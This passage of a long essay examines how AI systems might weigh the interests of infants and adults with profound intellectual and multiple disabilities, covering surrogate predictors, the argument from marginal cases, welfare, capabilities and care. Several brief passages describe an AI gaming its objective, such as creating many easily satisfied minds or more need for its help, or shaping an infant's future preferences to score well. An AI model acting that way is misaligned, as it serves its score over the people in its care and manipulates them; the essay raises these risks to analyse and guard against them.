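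Philosophers also objected that a patient's choice should rest on the patient's own reasons, not on what people of the same age and sex want. In 2024, Brian Earp and others responded by proposing a personalised version, which would involve further training a language model on the patient's own material, such as emails, social media posts, medical records and earlier treatment decisions. The model could then suggest what the patient would choose and give reasons that fit the patient's values. By 2025, Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad at UW Medicine in Seattle was developing an AI surrogate for hospital use. Current language models are far better than those of 2024 at imitating a person from their writing, so technical limits are unlikely to hold the idea back for long.

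For a patient like Brother Fox, a predictor that draws on his own writing could be a real improvement. Someone who has written letters for sixty years has left more evidence of his wishes than any relative can remember. Researchers can test the predictor on people who can still answer, and the stroke study shows that they should compare it with simply guessing that each person wants what most people want.

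A never-competent person supplies none of the data that either kind of predictor needs.

| Predictor | What it learns from | What it would have for a woman with lifelong PIMD |
|---|---|---|
| Based on a population | Choices of similar people who can answer a survey | Nobody as impaired as she is can answer |
| Personalised | Her own writing and past decisions | No writing, and decisions that other people made |

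The danger is that both the population version and the personalised model would produce a prediction even for a patient who has never made such a decision. If a doctor entered "female, 30, spinal curvature", the population version might report that 72 per cent of such patients accept the operation. That figure would come from patients who can understand why they wake up in pain. Applying it to a patient who cannot would repeat the argument that Liacos rejected in Saikewicz's case, that he should have chemotherapy because most people choose it. A personalised model would train on a medical file in which the patient's mother had signed every consent form. It would learn to predict the mother's decisions, and users would be told that these were the daughter's wishes, just as a facilitator's words are attributed to the disabled person in facilitated communication. Developers should build these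 systems to give no prediction when the patient has never made a decision of the relevant kind. A warning in small print would not be enough.

Infants are in a slightly better position than people with lifelong profound intellectual and multiple disabilities (PIMD), because researchers can ask adults who had a certain operation as babies whether they are glad their parents agreed to it. These adults were once in the patient's position, and their answers are real considered preferences. The sample leaves out babies who died and survivors who cannot answer, and most people are glad of a life they have got used to, but the answers are still better evidence than a guess. No comparable group exists for lifelong PIMD, because nobody recovers from it.

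A model could still help the guardian by predicting the effects of the operation instead of what the woman would say if she could talk. Trained on the records of patients with similar disabilities, it might estimate how often the operation eases breathing, how much pain follows and how many patients become distressed in hospital. Researchers can check these estimates against what happens to patients. The woman's mother could add how her daughter behaved during her last hospital stay.

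## The argument from marginal cases applied to preference-based AI

Nearly every method for finding out what a woman with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities (PIMD) wants would also work on a dog. A dog can press a switch for a treat, try living in two homes for two weeks each, and have an owner who knows what its whine means. Designers who give the woman, but not the dog, her own term in a system's objective need a reason for the difference, and the usual reasons fail if the argument from marginal cases is right.

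### Two forms of the argument

1. If one being deserves more moral consideration than another, there must be a morally relevant difference between them.
2. No mental capacity separates all humans from all animals. Some humans lack language, self-awareness and considered preferences, and some animals have minds at least as developed as theirs.
3. Being human is not a morally relevant difference in itself, and nor is anything else that all humans have and all animals lack.
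4. So if these humans have a certain moral status, animals with similar minds have it too.
5. These humans do have that status.
6. So animals with similar minds have it too.

The conditional form ends at step 4. Tanner (2011), in *The Argument from Marginal Cases*, presents it as a choice between saying that both groups are morally considerable and saying that neither is. The categorical form adds that the humans have this status and concludes that the animals do too. Someone can accept the conditional form and reason the other way, from the low status of animals to a low status for some humans. Frey, who denied that creatures without language have desires, partly accepted this reasoning. He thought that anyone who justifies painful experiments on animals by their benefits must be prepared to justify some on humans.

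How much the argument demands depends on what "status" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* explains that many philosophers treat full moral status as a threshold, so that everyone who reaches it has the same rights, however far above it they are. For a preference-learning AI, "status" means full consideration, which is more modest. An hour of cold for a dog would count as much as an equally unpleasant hour for a baby. That would not settle whether anyone may kill the dog, and it would not require treating the dog and the baby the same way.

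Current practice is far from this. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a drug on evidence from animals when testing whether it works in humans would be unethical. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* point out the odd result that an animal's similarity to us becomes a reason to experiment on it, because more similar animals provide better evidence. A man with PIMD might understand the research no better than a monkey does, but researchers are not allowed to enrol him in a harmful study that offers him no benefit.

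Daniel Dombrowski, who defended the argument from marginal cases in his book *Babies and Beasts* (1997), traces it to Porphyry, a third-century philosopher who argued against eating animals. Jeremy Bentham remarked that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby. Singer made the argument famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he used it to defend equal consideration of animals' pain, and Regan used it to argue that animals have rights. The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson, who opposed the argument, named it in 1977.

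Many people object to the word "marginal" because it suggests a few unusual humans at the edge of humanity, though everyone has been a baby. It also treats healthy adults as the real human beings and expects everyone else to prove that they qualify. Animal Ethics' *The argument from species overlap* calls the name misleading and adds that a defender of speciesism (favouring some beings because of their species) coined it. Oscar Horta prefers "species overlap". He objects in *The Scope of the Argument from Species Overlap* (2014) that the older name makes people think the argument concerns only mental capacities, when it also works against appeals to relationships. Faunalytics' *Species Overlap*, a summary of Horta's paper, includes emotional bonds among the criteria that some humans fail to meet. For example, a baby whom nobody has visited since birth may have no more of a bond with anyone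 than a stray cat has.

### What it does to "satisfy human preferences"

Under Russell's rule that a machine should satisfy human preferences, only preferences count, and only if they belong to humans. The table lists these two restrictions separately, along with the protection that comes from other people's concern.

| A being counts if | Baby with loving parents | Abandoned baby | Adult with PIMD | Dog |
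|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has considered preferences | No | No | No | No |
| It has behavioural preferences | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| It is human | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A principal cares about it | Yes | Perhaps not | If someone does | If it is a pet |

Under a test of considered preferences, babies, like dogs, would count only through the adults who care about them. Russell's definition of a preference, as a choice between two films of a whole future life, has this effect if a designer applies it strictly.

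If an AI counts the preferences of anyone whose behaviour reveals them, it will include nearly everyone, along with a great many animals. Hens will push through a heavy door to reach a nest box, which is better evidence of a preference than assessors have obtained from some people who hardly move. A designer who adopted this test to include those people would therefore find it easier to include hens.

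Using being human as the criterion gives the answer most people want, but that choice has not yet been justified. A rule that satisfied only men's preferences would draw an equally clear line. The defences below are attempts to explain why the line between humans and animals is a better one.

A principal's concern protects only the people and animals that the principal happens to love. A beloved pet dog would do well under this test, and a disabled man whose parents have died might do worse.

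Combining a test of minds with a test of relationships does not avoid the argument from marginal cases. Suppose a system gives each being a weight w = f(M, R), where M describes its mind and R its relationships. The function f can include any thresholds, exceptions or sliding scales. If a man and a chimpanzee have no relatives or friends, and their minds are alike in every respect that f considers, then M and R are the same for both, so f gives them the same weight. To weight them differently, the designer has to add another factor, such as species, ancestry, potential, what each might have been, or the effect on onlookers. The combined test is then only as sound as the reason for adding that factor.

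For example, a system could count anyone who has considered preferences or will later develop them, which would include nearly all babies but exclude adults with PIMD. Alternatively, it could count all sentient beings, meaning those that can feel, but give humans ten times the weight. Animals would fare much better than if they were ignored, but someone would still have to justify the factor of ten.

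A mixed rule makes more sense as a response to doubt. Suppose a designer is certain that every human should have a weight of 1, but thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that animals' equal interests deserve the same weight and a 70 per cent chance that they deserve none. A weight of about 0.3 for animals is then a reasonable compromise. It doesn't answer the argument, but it allows for the chance that the argument is right about animals, without making any infant's protection depend on whether it is.

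The conditional form is risky when applied to an AI system designed to be consistent. Suppose a system learns from human behaviour how much weight to give beings with different kinds of mind, and its designers remove species from the data because they regard it as a bias. At one mental level, 99 per cent of the beings are animals, to whom people give a weight of 0.05, and 1 per cent are humans, to whom people give a weight of 1. The single weight that fits these data with the smallest squared error is the average, 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.06. The system now treats like cases alike, but the humans' weight has fallen by 94 per cent. Some language models' answers to the medicine dilemmas already favoured a more capable chimpanzee over an impaired human. Designers who find the argument convincing should therefore fix the humans' weight first and adjust only the animals' weight.

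### What someone could become, or might have been

The most natural defence of treating babies differently from dogs is that most babies, unlike dogs, will one day have considered preferences. For babies, this argument has some force. Joel Feinberg's well-known reply was that having the potential for something does not by itself bring the rights that go with it. At the age of six, Jimmy Carter was a potential president, but this gave him no claim, not even a weak one, to command the US Navy.

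A baby's future also gives it a great deal to lose, as Marquis argued in explaining why killing is wrong, and an AI system can count that loss without treating potential as a source of special status. But neither the loss of a future nor the potential to develop considered preferences separates people with permanent impairments from animals. A dog has good years to lose too, and a woman who has had profound intellectual and multiple disabilities (PIMD) from birth will not develop considered preferences any more than the dog will.

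Some philosophers have stretched the idea of potential to include people with the most severe cognitive impairments. *Notes to Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* describes two attempts. S. Matthew Liao grounds moral status in having the genetic basis for moral agency. This would also include almost every human embryo, and it requires a doubtful distinction between genomes that contain that basis and genomes that don't. Russell DiSilvestro argues that even the most impaired person has the capacity to acquire the relevant capacities, if some future technology could supply them. But such a technology might also be able to give them to a chimpanzee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every living thing has the potential if the term is read broadly enough.

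In *What's Wrong with Speciesism?* (2016), Shelly Kagan suggested that someone who is not a person in the philosophical sense, but could have been one, has a higher moral status than an animal that never could have been. He called such beings "modal persons". A man whose brain lost oxygen during birth would qualify, because he would have been able to talk if the delivery had been easier.

In *Singer under fire, again. This time over speciesism*, Symons reports McMahan's objection that, on Kagan's view, a mature foetus's interests could matter more than the comparable interests of a severely impaired adult whose actual mental capacities were no higher. This is presumably because the foetus is much closer to becoming a person. Singer replied that Kagan had misread his case against speciesism.

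The view also has the ugly consequence that equal pain can count unequally. Suppose two care home residents have the same abilities and the same toothache. One lost oxygen at birth, and the other has a genetic condition that ruled out language from conception. If closeness to personhood matters, the first man's toothache counts for more. His loss of oxygen was a misfortune and may be a reason to compensate him, but it doesn't make his toothache more painful.

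### Belonging to a rational kind

Carl Cohen, who defended medical research on animals in a 1986 article, thought that rights belong to beings capable of moral judgement. In his view, babies have rights too, because humans are a kind of being capable of moral judgement, and nobody should test individual humans for that capacity. The libertarian Tibor Machan made a similar point by saying that a broken chair is still a chair. T. M. Scanlon stated the idea more carefully in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), where the beings to whom we must justify our actions include those "of a kind that is normally capable of judgment-sensitive attitudes". These attitudes, such as beliefs and intentions, respond to reasons.

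The reply is that other people's abilities are an odd basis for anyone's status. In *Our Fellow Creatures* (2005), McMahan defends "moral individualism", the view that how a being is treated should depend on its own characteristics. James Rachels imagined a chimpanzee that learned to read and write. If we must treat individuals by what is normal for their species, a university should reject the chimpanzee even if it writes good essays.

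Someone who bases full status on membership in a rational kind can answer that membership is sufficient but not necessary. *Slandering Speciesism* argues that people have ordinarily thought of being human in this way, as sufficient for our status but not necessary for it, and notes that cinema audiences readily accept the aliens in *Star Wars* as equals. The literate chimpanzee would then have full status because of its own abilities. But this leaves two routes to the same status, and only one of them has an explanation.

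It is also hard to say what is normal for humans. In *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, McMahan uses this problem to challenge the belief that low mental capacities are a misfortune in a human but not in an animal. The earliest members of our species may have had minds more like a present-day ape's than like ours. If the norm is an average over everyone who has ever lived, it shifts as the species changes, and our ancestors' lives get worse long after their deaths. If the norm depends on age as well as species, babies no longer count as badly off, but the usual decline of extreme old age also stops counting as a misfortune. Defenders reply that by "normal" they mean what humans are supposed to be like, not a statistical norm. McMahan answers that this is the same value judgement they were asked to defend.

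Another group of philosophers, including Cora Diamond and Stephen Mulhall, reject the search for a qualifying trait. They think "human being" is itself a moral concept. As children learn what a person is, they learn that people have names and that nobody eats them, even when they are dead. Mulhall thinks we treat severely disabled people as fully human because they share our embodied life and have suffered misfortunes that could have happened to any of us.

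This is a good description of how most people think. It explains why a nurse doesn't consult a theory before comforting a man who cannot speak. It is weaker when people who have the concept disagree about whom it covers, as they do about embryos. Designers also have to turn it into an instruction for an AI that did not learn the concept by growing up among people.

### Ties of birth and relationships of care

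Scanlon's second suggestion is that being born to a human gives other humans a strong reason to treat someone as one of their own. A trustee can then speak for a person who cannot, and object on their behalf to rules that would harm them. The trustee would appeal to what any human has reason to want, as far as the person could benefit from it. This approach is attractive for a system that already relies on guardians, but a trustee could just as well object for a pig, and Scanlon leaves that possibility open. In *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, Wasserman and McMahan accept that representatives help many people with cognitive limitations take part in social and political life, but argue that representatives cannot secure equality for the most radically limited.

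McMahan also doubts that the human species is the sort of group that creates special duties. People can take pride in being Welsh partly because other people aren't, but hardly anyone's sense of who they are depends on not being some other animal. Bernard Williams thought this was only because humans have never had to deal with another creature that could talk back to them, and that we might show loyalty to our own species if we did.

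McMahan's more important test concerns an intelligent, morally sensitive Martian. The Martian has to respect impaired humans' status if they have it because they belong to a rational kind, but has no such reason if they have it because of a tie of birth, which the Martian doesn't share. An AI is in the same position, since no mother gave birth to it. An AI that acts strictly as an agent for humans could still be partial towards their kin, as a solicitor is towards a client, but one that worked out for itself which reasons applied to it might conclude that kinship didn't. Relying on kinship to protect babies from a very capable AI therefore means relying on the AI to keep acting for humans.

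Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has profound cognitive disabilities, gives relationships a deeper role. In *At the Margins of Moral Personhood* (2005), she argues that an account of moral personhood must include them. She has long stressed that everyone is some mother's child. Someone who treats Sesha as worthless also wrongs the person who has spent decades caring for her, and a society that values that care must also value the person who receives it.

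The usual objection is that some people are loved less than others. If impaired people have full status only for their families, and everyone else merely has to respect the families' obligations, their protection resembles indirect counting, except that it depends on a duty instead of a preference. Little of that protection remains when the relatives die. Kittay can reply that a person is still some mother's child after the mother has died or left. That position is better, but it depends on having been born to a human rather than on an existing relationship, so it faces the same difficulties as Scanlon's tie of birth.

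Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum tried to base moral status on relationships without making it depend on whether someone is lucky enough to have them. Their 2014 paper on "person-rearing relationships" starts from the way adults bring up children. When a father chats to a babbling baby and waits for its turn, the babble becomes a first, incomplete attempt at conversation, because he is guiding the baby towards the real thing. A dog that barks back is not learning to converse. In their view, the baby's capacity to take part in such a relationship raises its status, so an abandoned baby has the same status as a loved one.

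This is probably the best relational defence for infants. It is less secure for people with permanent impairments, because it requires the father's guidance to have some success. Requiring complete success would exclude many of them, while accepting partial success might include some apes. In the 1960s, for example, Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe much like a human child and taught her to use signs.

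### The danger of drawing a line among humans

Peter Carruthers, in *The Animals Issue* (1992), thinks of morality as the set of rules that rational people would agree to live by. Animals can't agree to rules, so in his view they have no direct moral standing. Babies can't either, but Carruthers argues that the rational parties would include them anyway. A rule that left some humans out would invite abuse, because there is no sharp boundary between a baby and an adult, or between a severely impaired adult and a slow one. The boundary between humans and animals is much easier to see. People also love their children too much to live peacefully under a rule that excluded them.

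The fear of abuse is reasonable, given what governments have done to disabled people. *The Argument from Marginal Cases and the Slippery Slope Objection* (Tanner, 2009) addresses this kind of defence, which protects babies in order to prevent the abuse of others. The main reply is that this protects babies for the wrong reason, since it implies that torturing a baby is wrong because of the effect on everybody else. The defence also depends on facts that could change. Ancient Greek and Roman families sometimes left unwanted newborns to die, yet their societies went on protecting older children.

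AI weakens the defence further. The slope is slippery because people make mistakes and lie about who falls on which side of a line. A machine that could measure everyone's mental capacities accurately would remove much of that danger, and with it Carruthers's main reason for including severely impaired adults. But these adults should not lose their protection because tests of mental capacity have improved.

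### McMahan's revision and Kittay's reply

McMahan accepts most of the argument and draws a conclusion that few people like. He asks students why it would be worse to kill one of them than one of the squirrels outside the window. They always mention self-consciousness, planning, language or reasoning, and he cannot remember any student answering that it is because they are human. He agrees with them, but it follows that the "radically cognitively limited", his term for humans whose mental capacities and potential have never been higher than a chimpanzee's, cannot have the same status for the same reason.

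He proposes that beliefs about animals and beliefs about these humans converge, with those about animals changing a great deal and those about humans changing less. He doesn't think that society should treat these people as it now treats animals. He also rejects simply giving animals the moral status these humans have now. If it is seriously wrong to kill an infant born without most of its brain, who will never be conscious, consistency would make it seriously wrong to kill an animal that has no consciousness, which he finds unacceptable.

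That argument applies to very few people, since it shows at most that someone who can never feel anything lacks a particular protection. It gives no reason to lower the weight of a woman who feels pain, likes music and knows her father. A system that gave equal weight to equal interests would leave out only those who, like an infant who is never conscious, have no experiences to weigh.

McMahan's positive proposal is more useful to a designer than his scepticism. He distinguishes someone's well-being from their "fortune", which is how well they are doing compared with what their own capacities allow, and suggests aiming for equal fortune. Suppose that, on a common scale, the best life open to a woman with PIMD is 20 and the best life open to her brother is 100, with 0 as the worst for both. She is at 10 and he is at 70, so her fortune is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 and his is 70 ÷ 100 = 0.7. No amount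 of help could raise her well-being to 70, but better care might raise it to 14, which would make her fortune equal to his.

This is the same formula that gives everyone a range from 0 to 1, but a person's capacities set the ends of the range instead of their preferences. It therefore avoids the absurdity of treating one known preference, for music over silence, as a whole life. But someone has to choose the figure of 20. McMahan is confident that it would be low, because deep friendship, difficult achievements and knowledge are out of the woman's reach. Kittay would say that a stranger should not put a number on the joy in her daughter's life. The formula also does not account for species, so a pig at 2 out of a possible 10 has a fortune of 0.2 and would take priority over them both.

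McMahan adds that nobody argues for giving these people a disproportionate share of resources, though equality of well-being seems to require it, and infers that belief in their equal status may not be very deeply held. This inference is doubtful, because rich countries already spend many times more on caring for a person with PIMD than on an average citizen, and hardly anyone campaigns to stop it.

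Kittay disputes the starting point, writing that she does not know what it means to say that a human has the cognition of an animal. McMahan replies that a newly conscious foetus has less capacity than an adult chimpanzee for self-awareness, understanding signs, social life or working out how to get what it wants. A few years later, the child has more of all of these. He argues that development has no sudden leaps, so the human and the chimpanzee are broadly comparable at some stage, and an injury or a genetic defect could stop development there.

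He is probably right that such people exist, but he concedes in a footnote that some people with severe limitations plainly appreciate music and may therefore fall outside his category. Sesha could well be one of them. The theory covers only a few people, and nobody can reliably identify them, so it is a poor guide to how a machine should treat the residents of a care home.

Singer, McMahan and Kittay met at a conference on cognitive disability that Stony Brook University organised in New York in 2008. BioEdge's *"Imagination-expanding" views* cites a report by Erik Parens of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, that Singer told the audience some animals have more self-awareness and higher IQs than profoundly impaired humans, and therefore more moral worth. An IQ test for humans makes little sense for a gorilla. In *Speciesism and moral status* (2009), Singer proposes replacing the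 belief that all human lives have equal value with a graduated view that also covers animals. This view concerns the value of lives, so it is compatible with giving equal pains equal weight.

### Whether the comparison does harm

Many disabled people and their families object to the argument's initial comparison between disabled people and animals. Officials who kept disabled people in filthy wards often described them as animals. A philosopher may make the comparison to help pigs, but a reader who accepts only the conditional form of the argument may decide to think less of the humans instead. Licia Carlson and Kittay are among the critics who find the comparison offensive and unnecessary.

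The critics also accuse philosophers of getting the facts wrong. Singer once wrote that nobody could expect a child with Down's syndrome to chat about the latest Woody Allen film. In *More untimely stuff about disability* (2008), Michael Bérubé, a literary scholar whose son Jamie has Down's syndrome, recounts his response at the Stony Brook conference. He told the audience that he and Jamie had been discussing the film *Babe* for five years, including theories about why humans eat some animals and not others.

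Jamie can talk, so he was never an example of what the argument needs. The mistake still matters because it shows how easily an intelligent observer can underestimate a whole group. Eva and Jeffrey Kittay make a humbler point about people who can't talk. In a reply to Singer, they write that neither the philosopher nor the parent of a disabled child knows for sure what the child knows, or what an elephant knows.

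Defenders of the argument reply that nearly all of them use it to improve the treatment of animals, and that it doesn't depend on any particular person's abilities, because a hypothetical human is enough to test a principle. Both replies are fair as far as the logic goes. Babies alone would refute the claim that only beings with considered preferences matter, so many discussions don't need to mention disability. Disability becomes relevant only when someone replies that babies matter because of their potential.

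Software that categorizes people by cognitive ability may also treat them according to the category, which can affect the abilities they develop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people who spend time with someone who at first seemed unable to communicate often discover more about that person's interests and moods. People also talk, gesture and smile at other humans in ways they don't with animals, and this can bring out abilities that would not otherwise have developed. A care system that had classified a woman as having "animal-level cognition" might stop talking to her. She would then have less to respond to, and her silence would seem to confirm the label. Whatever designers conclude about moral status, they have a good practical reason to presume that every human might understand, because a mistaken presumption wastes only a few sentences.

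### Counting every sentient being

The remaining option is to accept the conclusion and widen the set of principals. Moret proposes this for coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's plan to have an AI follow humanity's idealised wishes. Moret's version would extrapolate the wishes of every sentient being, including future ones.

He defends it by imagining narrower versions, such as an AI that extrapolated only men's wishes. This might turn out well for women if men who had thought long enough wanted to treat women as equals, but few people would take that chance when they could simply include women. Moret thinks animals are in the same position under a plan that includes only humans, and at greater risk, because humans care less about animals than about one another.

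Arbital gives reasons for leaving other mammals out. Including them might be a mistake, and if it isn't, humans who had thought about it would choose to protect them anyway. Their extrapolated wishes might also be very strange. But Arbital admits that both reasons would equally justify including only the people who build the AI. Its argument for including other humans is political, because they can support the project or get angry about it and other mammals can't.

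Babies can't support or obstruct anything either. Arbital includes them because leaving out powerless people seems unkind and because their relatives might take offence. Moret replies that it is just as unkind to leave out powerless animals, and that earlier generations would have found it natural to exclude many humans. He is right that Arbital is inconsistent, since only the second reason clearly favours a baby over a calf, and it protects the baby only because its relatives would object. *CEV*, a utilitarian critique of Yudkowsky's plan, calls any choice of which minds to include arbitrary. That goes too far, because the ability to feel is a much better reason to include a being than the ability to complain.

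The great advantage of Moret's rule for infants and people with PIMD is that a being qualifies if there is a non-negligible chance that it is sentient. Nobody has to show that they have a concept of themselves, that they will grow up, or that anyone loves them. Almost the only humans in doubt would be those who probably feel nothing, such as infants born without most of their brain.

Including animals' preferences doesn't reduce a baby's influence compared with its parents'. There are about 8 billion humans and more than 25 billion chickens, so if every being had equal influence, every human's share would fall by the same proportion, at least three-quarters. Most of what the chickens want, such as room to move and freedom from pain, conflicts mainly with what adults like to eat, not with anything the baby needs.

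Including future beings is harder. Moret warns against telling an AI to satisfy everyone who will exist after it acts, because it could raise its score by creating vast numbers of simple minds with easily satisfied wishes. A newborn that wants only milk, warmth and company is close to such a mind. Moret would instead have the AI consult only those who exist at the time and add each new being once it comes into existence. Babies would then have full standing as soon as they existed, but the AI would have no reason to create vast numbers of them.

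Extrapolation is the weakest part of the proposal. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) observed that nothing in a six-month-old's mind aims at becoming an adult; that direction comes from its genes and its parents. If an AI extrapolated the baby's wishes alone, it might produce a kind of super-infant that never joined human life. He preferred to rely on humanity's combined wishes, both to keep babies developing as usual and to settle whether chimpanzees should be admitted later.

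Moret accepts that nobody knows what a squirrel would want after such an upgrade, but he thinks this is no reason to exclude squirrels, since humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either. The cases differ more than he allows. A typical adult's upgraded self would start from values the adult already has, whereas the upgrade would have to supply most of the values for a squirrel, a newborn or a woman with PIMD. All three already want pain to stop, so the upgrade would not have to supply that wish.

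Moret warns that an AI that aims to benefit digital minds might create huge numbers of them and misjudge their suffering. Moret also warns that if powerful people strongly oppose including animals, trying to include them anyway could leave animals worse off. Neither risk is a reason to delay including infants and people with PIMD. A designer who fears the opposition could give these groups terms of their own now, without waiting for philosophers to agree about animals, and keep the weight given to animals open to revision. If the argument from marginal cases is sound, this would be unfair to animals, though no more unfair than ignoring them altogether.

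## Aiming at welfare, care or social roles instead of preferences

A designer who gives a baby its own term in an AI's objective still has to decide what the term measures. Preferences capture only part of what is good for a baby, and a woman with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities (PIMD) who faces a risky spinal operation has no preference about it. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several other targets, usually with ordinary adults in mind.

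### Welfare or interests

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI could follow. The table applies them to people who cannot speak for themselves.

| What the AI would follow | For a newborn | For an adult with PIMD |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | None, or a few simple signals |
| The intention behind an instruction | None | Sometimes clear, as when someone pushes a spoon away |
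| Preferences that behaviour reveals | Milk, warmth, comfort | Favourite music, food and company |
| Preferences the person would have if rational and informed | Mostly undefined | Mostly undefined |
| Interests, or what is objectively best for the person | Health, safety, affection, medical decisions | The same |
| Values, or what the AI morally ought to do | Depends on whose values | Depends on whose values |

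Interests are the first target in the table that covers every decision a carer has to make. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, lists health, security, nutrition, shelter, education, autonomy, relationships and a sense of self-worth among the usual parts of well-being, and thinks people disagree less about these than about which goals are rational. Aiming at interests also helps people who have learned to want little because they have had little. A man who has spent forty years on a ward with nothing to do may show no wish to go outside. A system that followed his behaviour would leave him indoors, but one that aimed at his interests would arrange a few trips and see how he responded.

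Someone has to define welfare, and the definitions can conflict. Suppose a mild sedative would keep a woman with PIMD comfortable all day. The drug looks like a success if welfare means how she feels, but terrible if it includes activity and relationships, because she would doze through her father's visits. Watching her more closely would not settle this, since how she feels is not in dispute. The choice of measurement also matters, because a system that judged a baby's welfare by how little the baby cried could score well by using a sedative.

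The usual objection to aiming at welfare is that it is paternalistic, meaning that it overrides people's choices for their own good. This objection is weak for a newborn, who has made no considered choices. It is stronger for an adult with PIMD, whose likes and refusals a confident expert might dismiss, and stronger still for someone a doctor has wrongly judged unable to understand. A welfare-based system should at least treat every refusal as evidence of distress and look for a gentler way to do what the person refused.

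Gabriel thinks interests are an incomplete target because stealing might be in someone's interest, and because an AI also needs principles for weighing people's interests against each other and for deciding whose interests count. This is a fair point about AI in general, but once an AI's objective includes a separate term for a baby, the point is no reason to avoid measuring the baby's good by its interests.

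### Capabilities

One well-developed account of interests asks what people are actually able to do and be. The economist Amartya Sen introduced this "capabilities" approach, and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum turned it into a list. *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum's main work on disability, argues that a just society gets everyone above a minimum level of ten capabilities:

- living a life of normal length
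- bodily health
- bodily integrity, which includes safety from assault
- using the senses, imagination and thought
- emotional attachment
- practical reason, or planning one's own life
- affiliation with other people
- living with concern for animals and nature
- play
- control over one's political and material surroundings

Nussbaum wants governments to give most adults opportunities and let them choose whether to use them, because fasting, unlike starving, is a choice. For young children and some adults with severe cognitive impairments, she would often aim at the result instead. A home AI system that followed her view would make sure a baby was fed, but would only need to keep food in the house for the baby's parents.

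Nussbaum insists on the same list of capabilities for Eva Kittay's daughter Sesha as for everyone else. She argues that a shorter list for disabled people would give governments an excuse to stop helping those who could have done more than anyone expected. Where Sesha cannot exercise a capability herself, a guardian should exercise it for her, and Nussbaum later extended this to voting. But she regards it as a misfortune that Sesha cannot attain some capabilities, and doubts that the life of someone in a permanent vegetative state is a human life in the relevant sense. Both judgements rely on a species norm, and McMahan's objections make such a norm hard to defend.

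The list has advantages for a woman with PIMD, such as including play and affection, which a system that measured only comfort could neglect. But a machine also needs a formula for deciding which capabilities to improve. Suppose each capability runs from 0 to 10, with a minimum of 5. The woman is at 0 for practical reason, which nothing can change, and at 4 for health, which better care could raise to 6. A system that maximised the number of people above every minimum would do nothing for her, because she can never reach the minimum for practical reason. A system that always worked on the largest shortfall would spend its whole budget trying to teach her to plan. One that reduced the total shortfall would raise her health to 5 and then stop, although 6 was possible. The best formula would probably reward any improvement, but give extra weight to improvements below the minimum.

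### Care and the grounds for refusing a wish

Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, asks how close AI alignment has come to looking after people. A machine that infers someone's goals and adopts them does part of what a carer does. But it can normally learn only goals that people can demonstrate, at least imperfectly, which is a problem for a child with limited motor skills or an old person who can hardly move. Carers also give help that nobody asked for and sometimes have to refuse requests.

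Christian suggests four reasons a parent might refuse a child's wish. These reasons seem to apply differently to someone who will never become a competent adult. Suppose a man with PIMD keeps pulling off the mask that helps him breathe at night, and a system has to decide whether to call someone to put it back on.

The first ground is that the carer has wishes too. A parent does not want a child to push metal into an electrical socket, and that wish overrides the child's. In the man's case, this ground gives the system no reason to call unless somebody wants him to wear the mask, and a night carer's wish for a quiet shift would be a reason not to call.

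The second is that the child's future self will be grateful. The man will never look back and approve of what his carers did, but the same reasoning may still work over short periods. If he wakes cheerful after a night with the mask and with a headache after a night without it, the system can act on behalf of his next-morning self.

Alternatively, when a person's goals conflict, perhaps a carer should serve the "higher" ones. The man wants the mask off but presumably also dislikes waking short of breath. His carers can estimate which desire is stronger, but he has never taken a view on which should take priority over the other, so neither is higher by his own standards.

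The last ground, an objective view of what is good for someone, applies to him as much as to anyone. Christian cites the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's finding that wanting and liking depend on separate brain systems. This distinction is useful for people without language, because a system can compare what the man reaches for with how he seems afterwards. If he tears at the mask but sleeps well once it is on, that is some evidence that he benefits from it. Refusing his wish on this ground means judging his welfare, which is difficult.

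Christian also draws two requirements for carers from E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which a Machine feeds and houses everyone, and infants who seem likely to grow too strong for that life are killed. Carers must accept people as they are, and must help them to care for one another and eventually manage without a carer. The first requirement suits people with PIMD very well. The second suits infants, but a man with PIMD will need care all his life. Christian concedes that hospice care can't aim at independence either, and says it should follow the spirit of the idea where possible. For the man with PIMD, that could mean a switch that lets him start his own music.

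None of this gives a machine a number to maximise, and rewarding it for each act of care would be a mistake. The economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her younger brother use the toilet, and soon found her forcing him to drink water. A system rewarded for every nappy it changed would also have an incentive to create more need for its help.

### What the infant will later endorse

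Refusing a toddler a third biscuit is easier to justify if the adult it becomes will agree. A designer might extend this idea and judge everything a system does for an infant by the standards the infant will eventually hold. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call this rule "final reward":

U = Σ R<sub>θ_H</sub>(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

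Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is what the AI does, and θ_H is the person's state of mind, including beliefs, emotions and preferences, at the last step, H. R is the reward that a person in that state of mind would give each step, and the AI maximises the total.

The rule is circular because the AI's actions help to determine θ_H. Suppose one upbringing produces an adult who wants to travel, paint and argue, and who rates that upbringing at 70 out of 100. Another produces an adult who wants little beyond what the system already supplies, and who rates that upbringing at 95. The system chooses the second upbringing. Asking the adults whether they approve doesn't solve the problem, because each upbringing shapes the standards the adult uses to judge it. Carroll and colleagues, who include Russell, warn that final reward gives an AI "carte blanche" to influence people.

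Infants are probably more exposed than anyone to having their preferences shaped by AI. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people form preferences through interaction, partly with technology, and cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's view that early conditions shape people's core values. They want designers to govern how preferences develop, so that the changes are free of manipulation and people endorse them on reflection. The ban on manipulation would help an infant, but the endorsement would have to come from the adult the infant becomes, whose preferences the system helped form.

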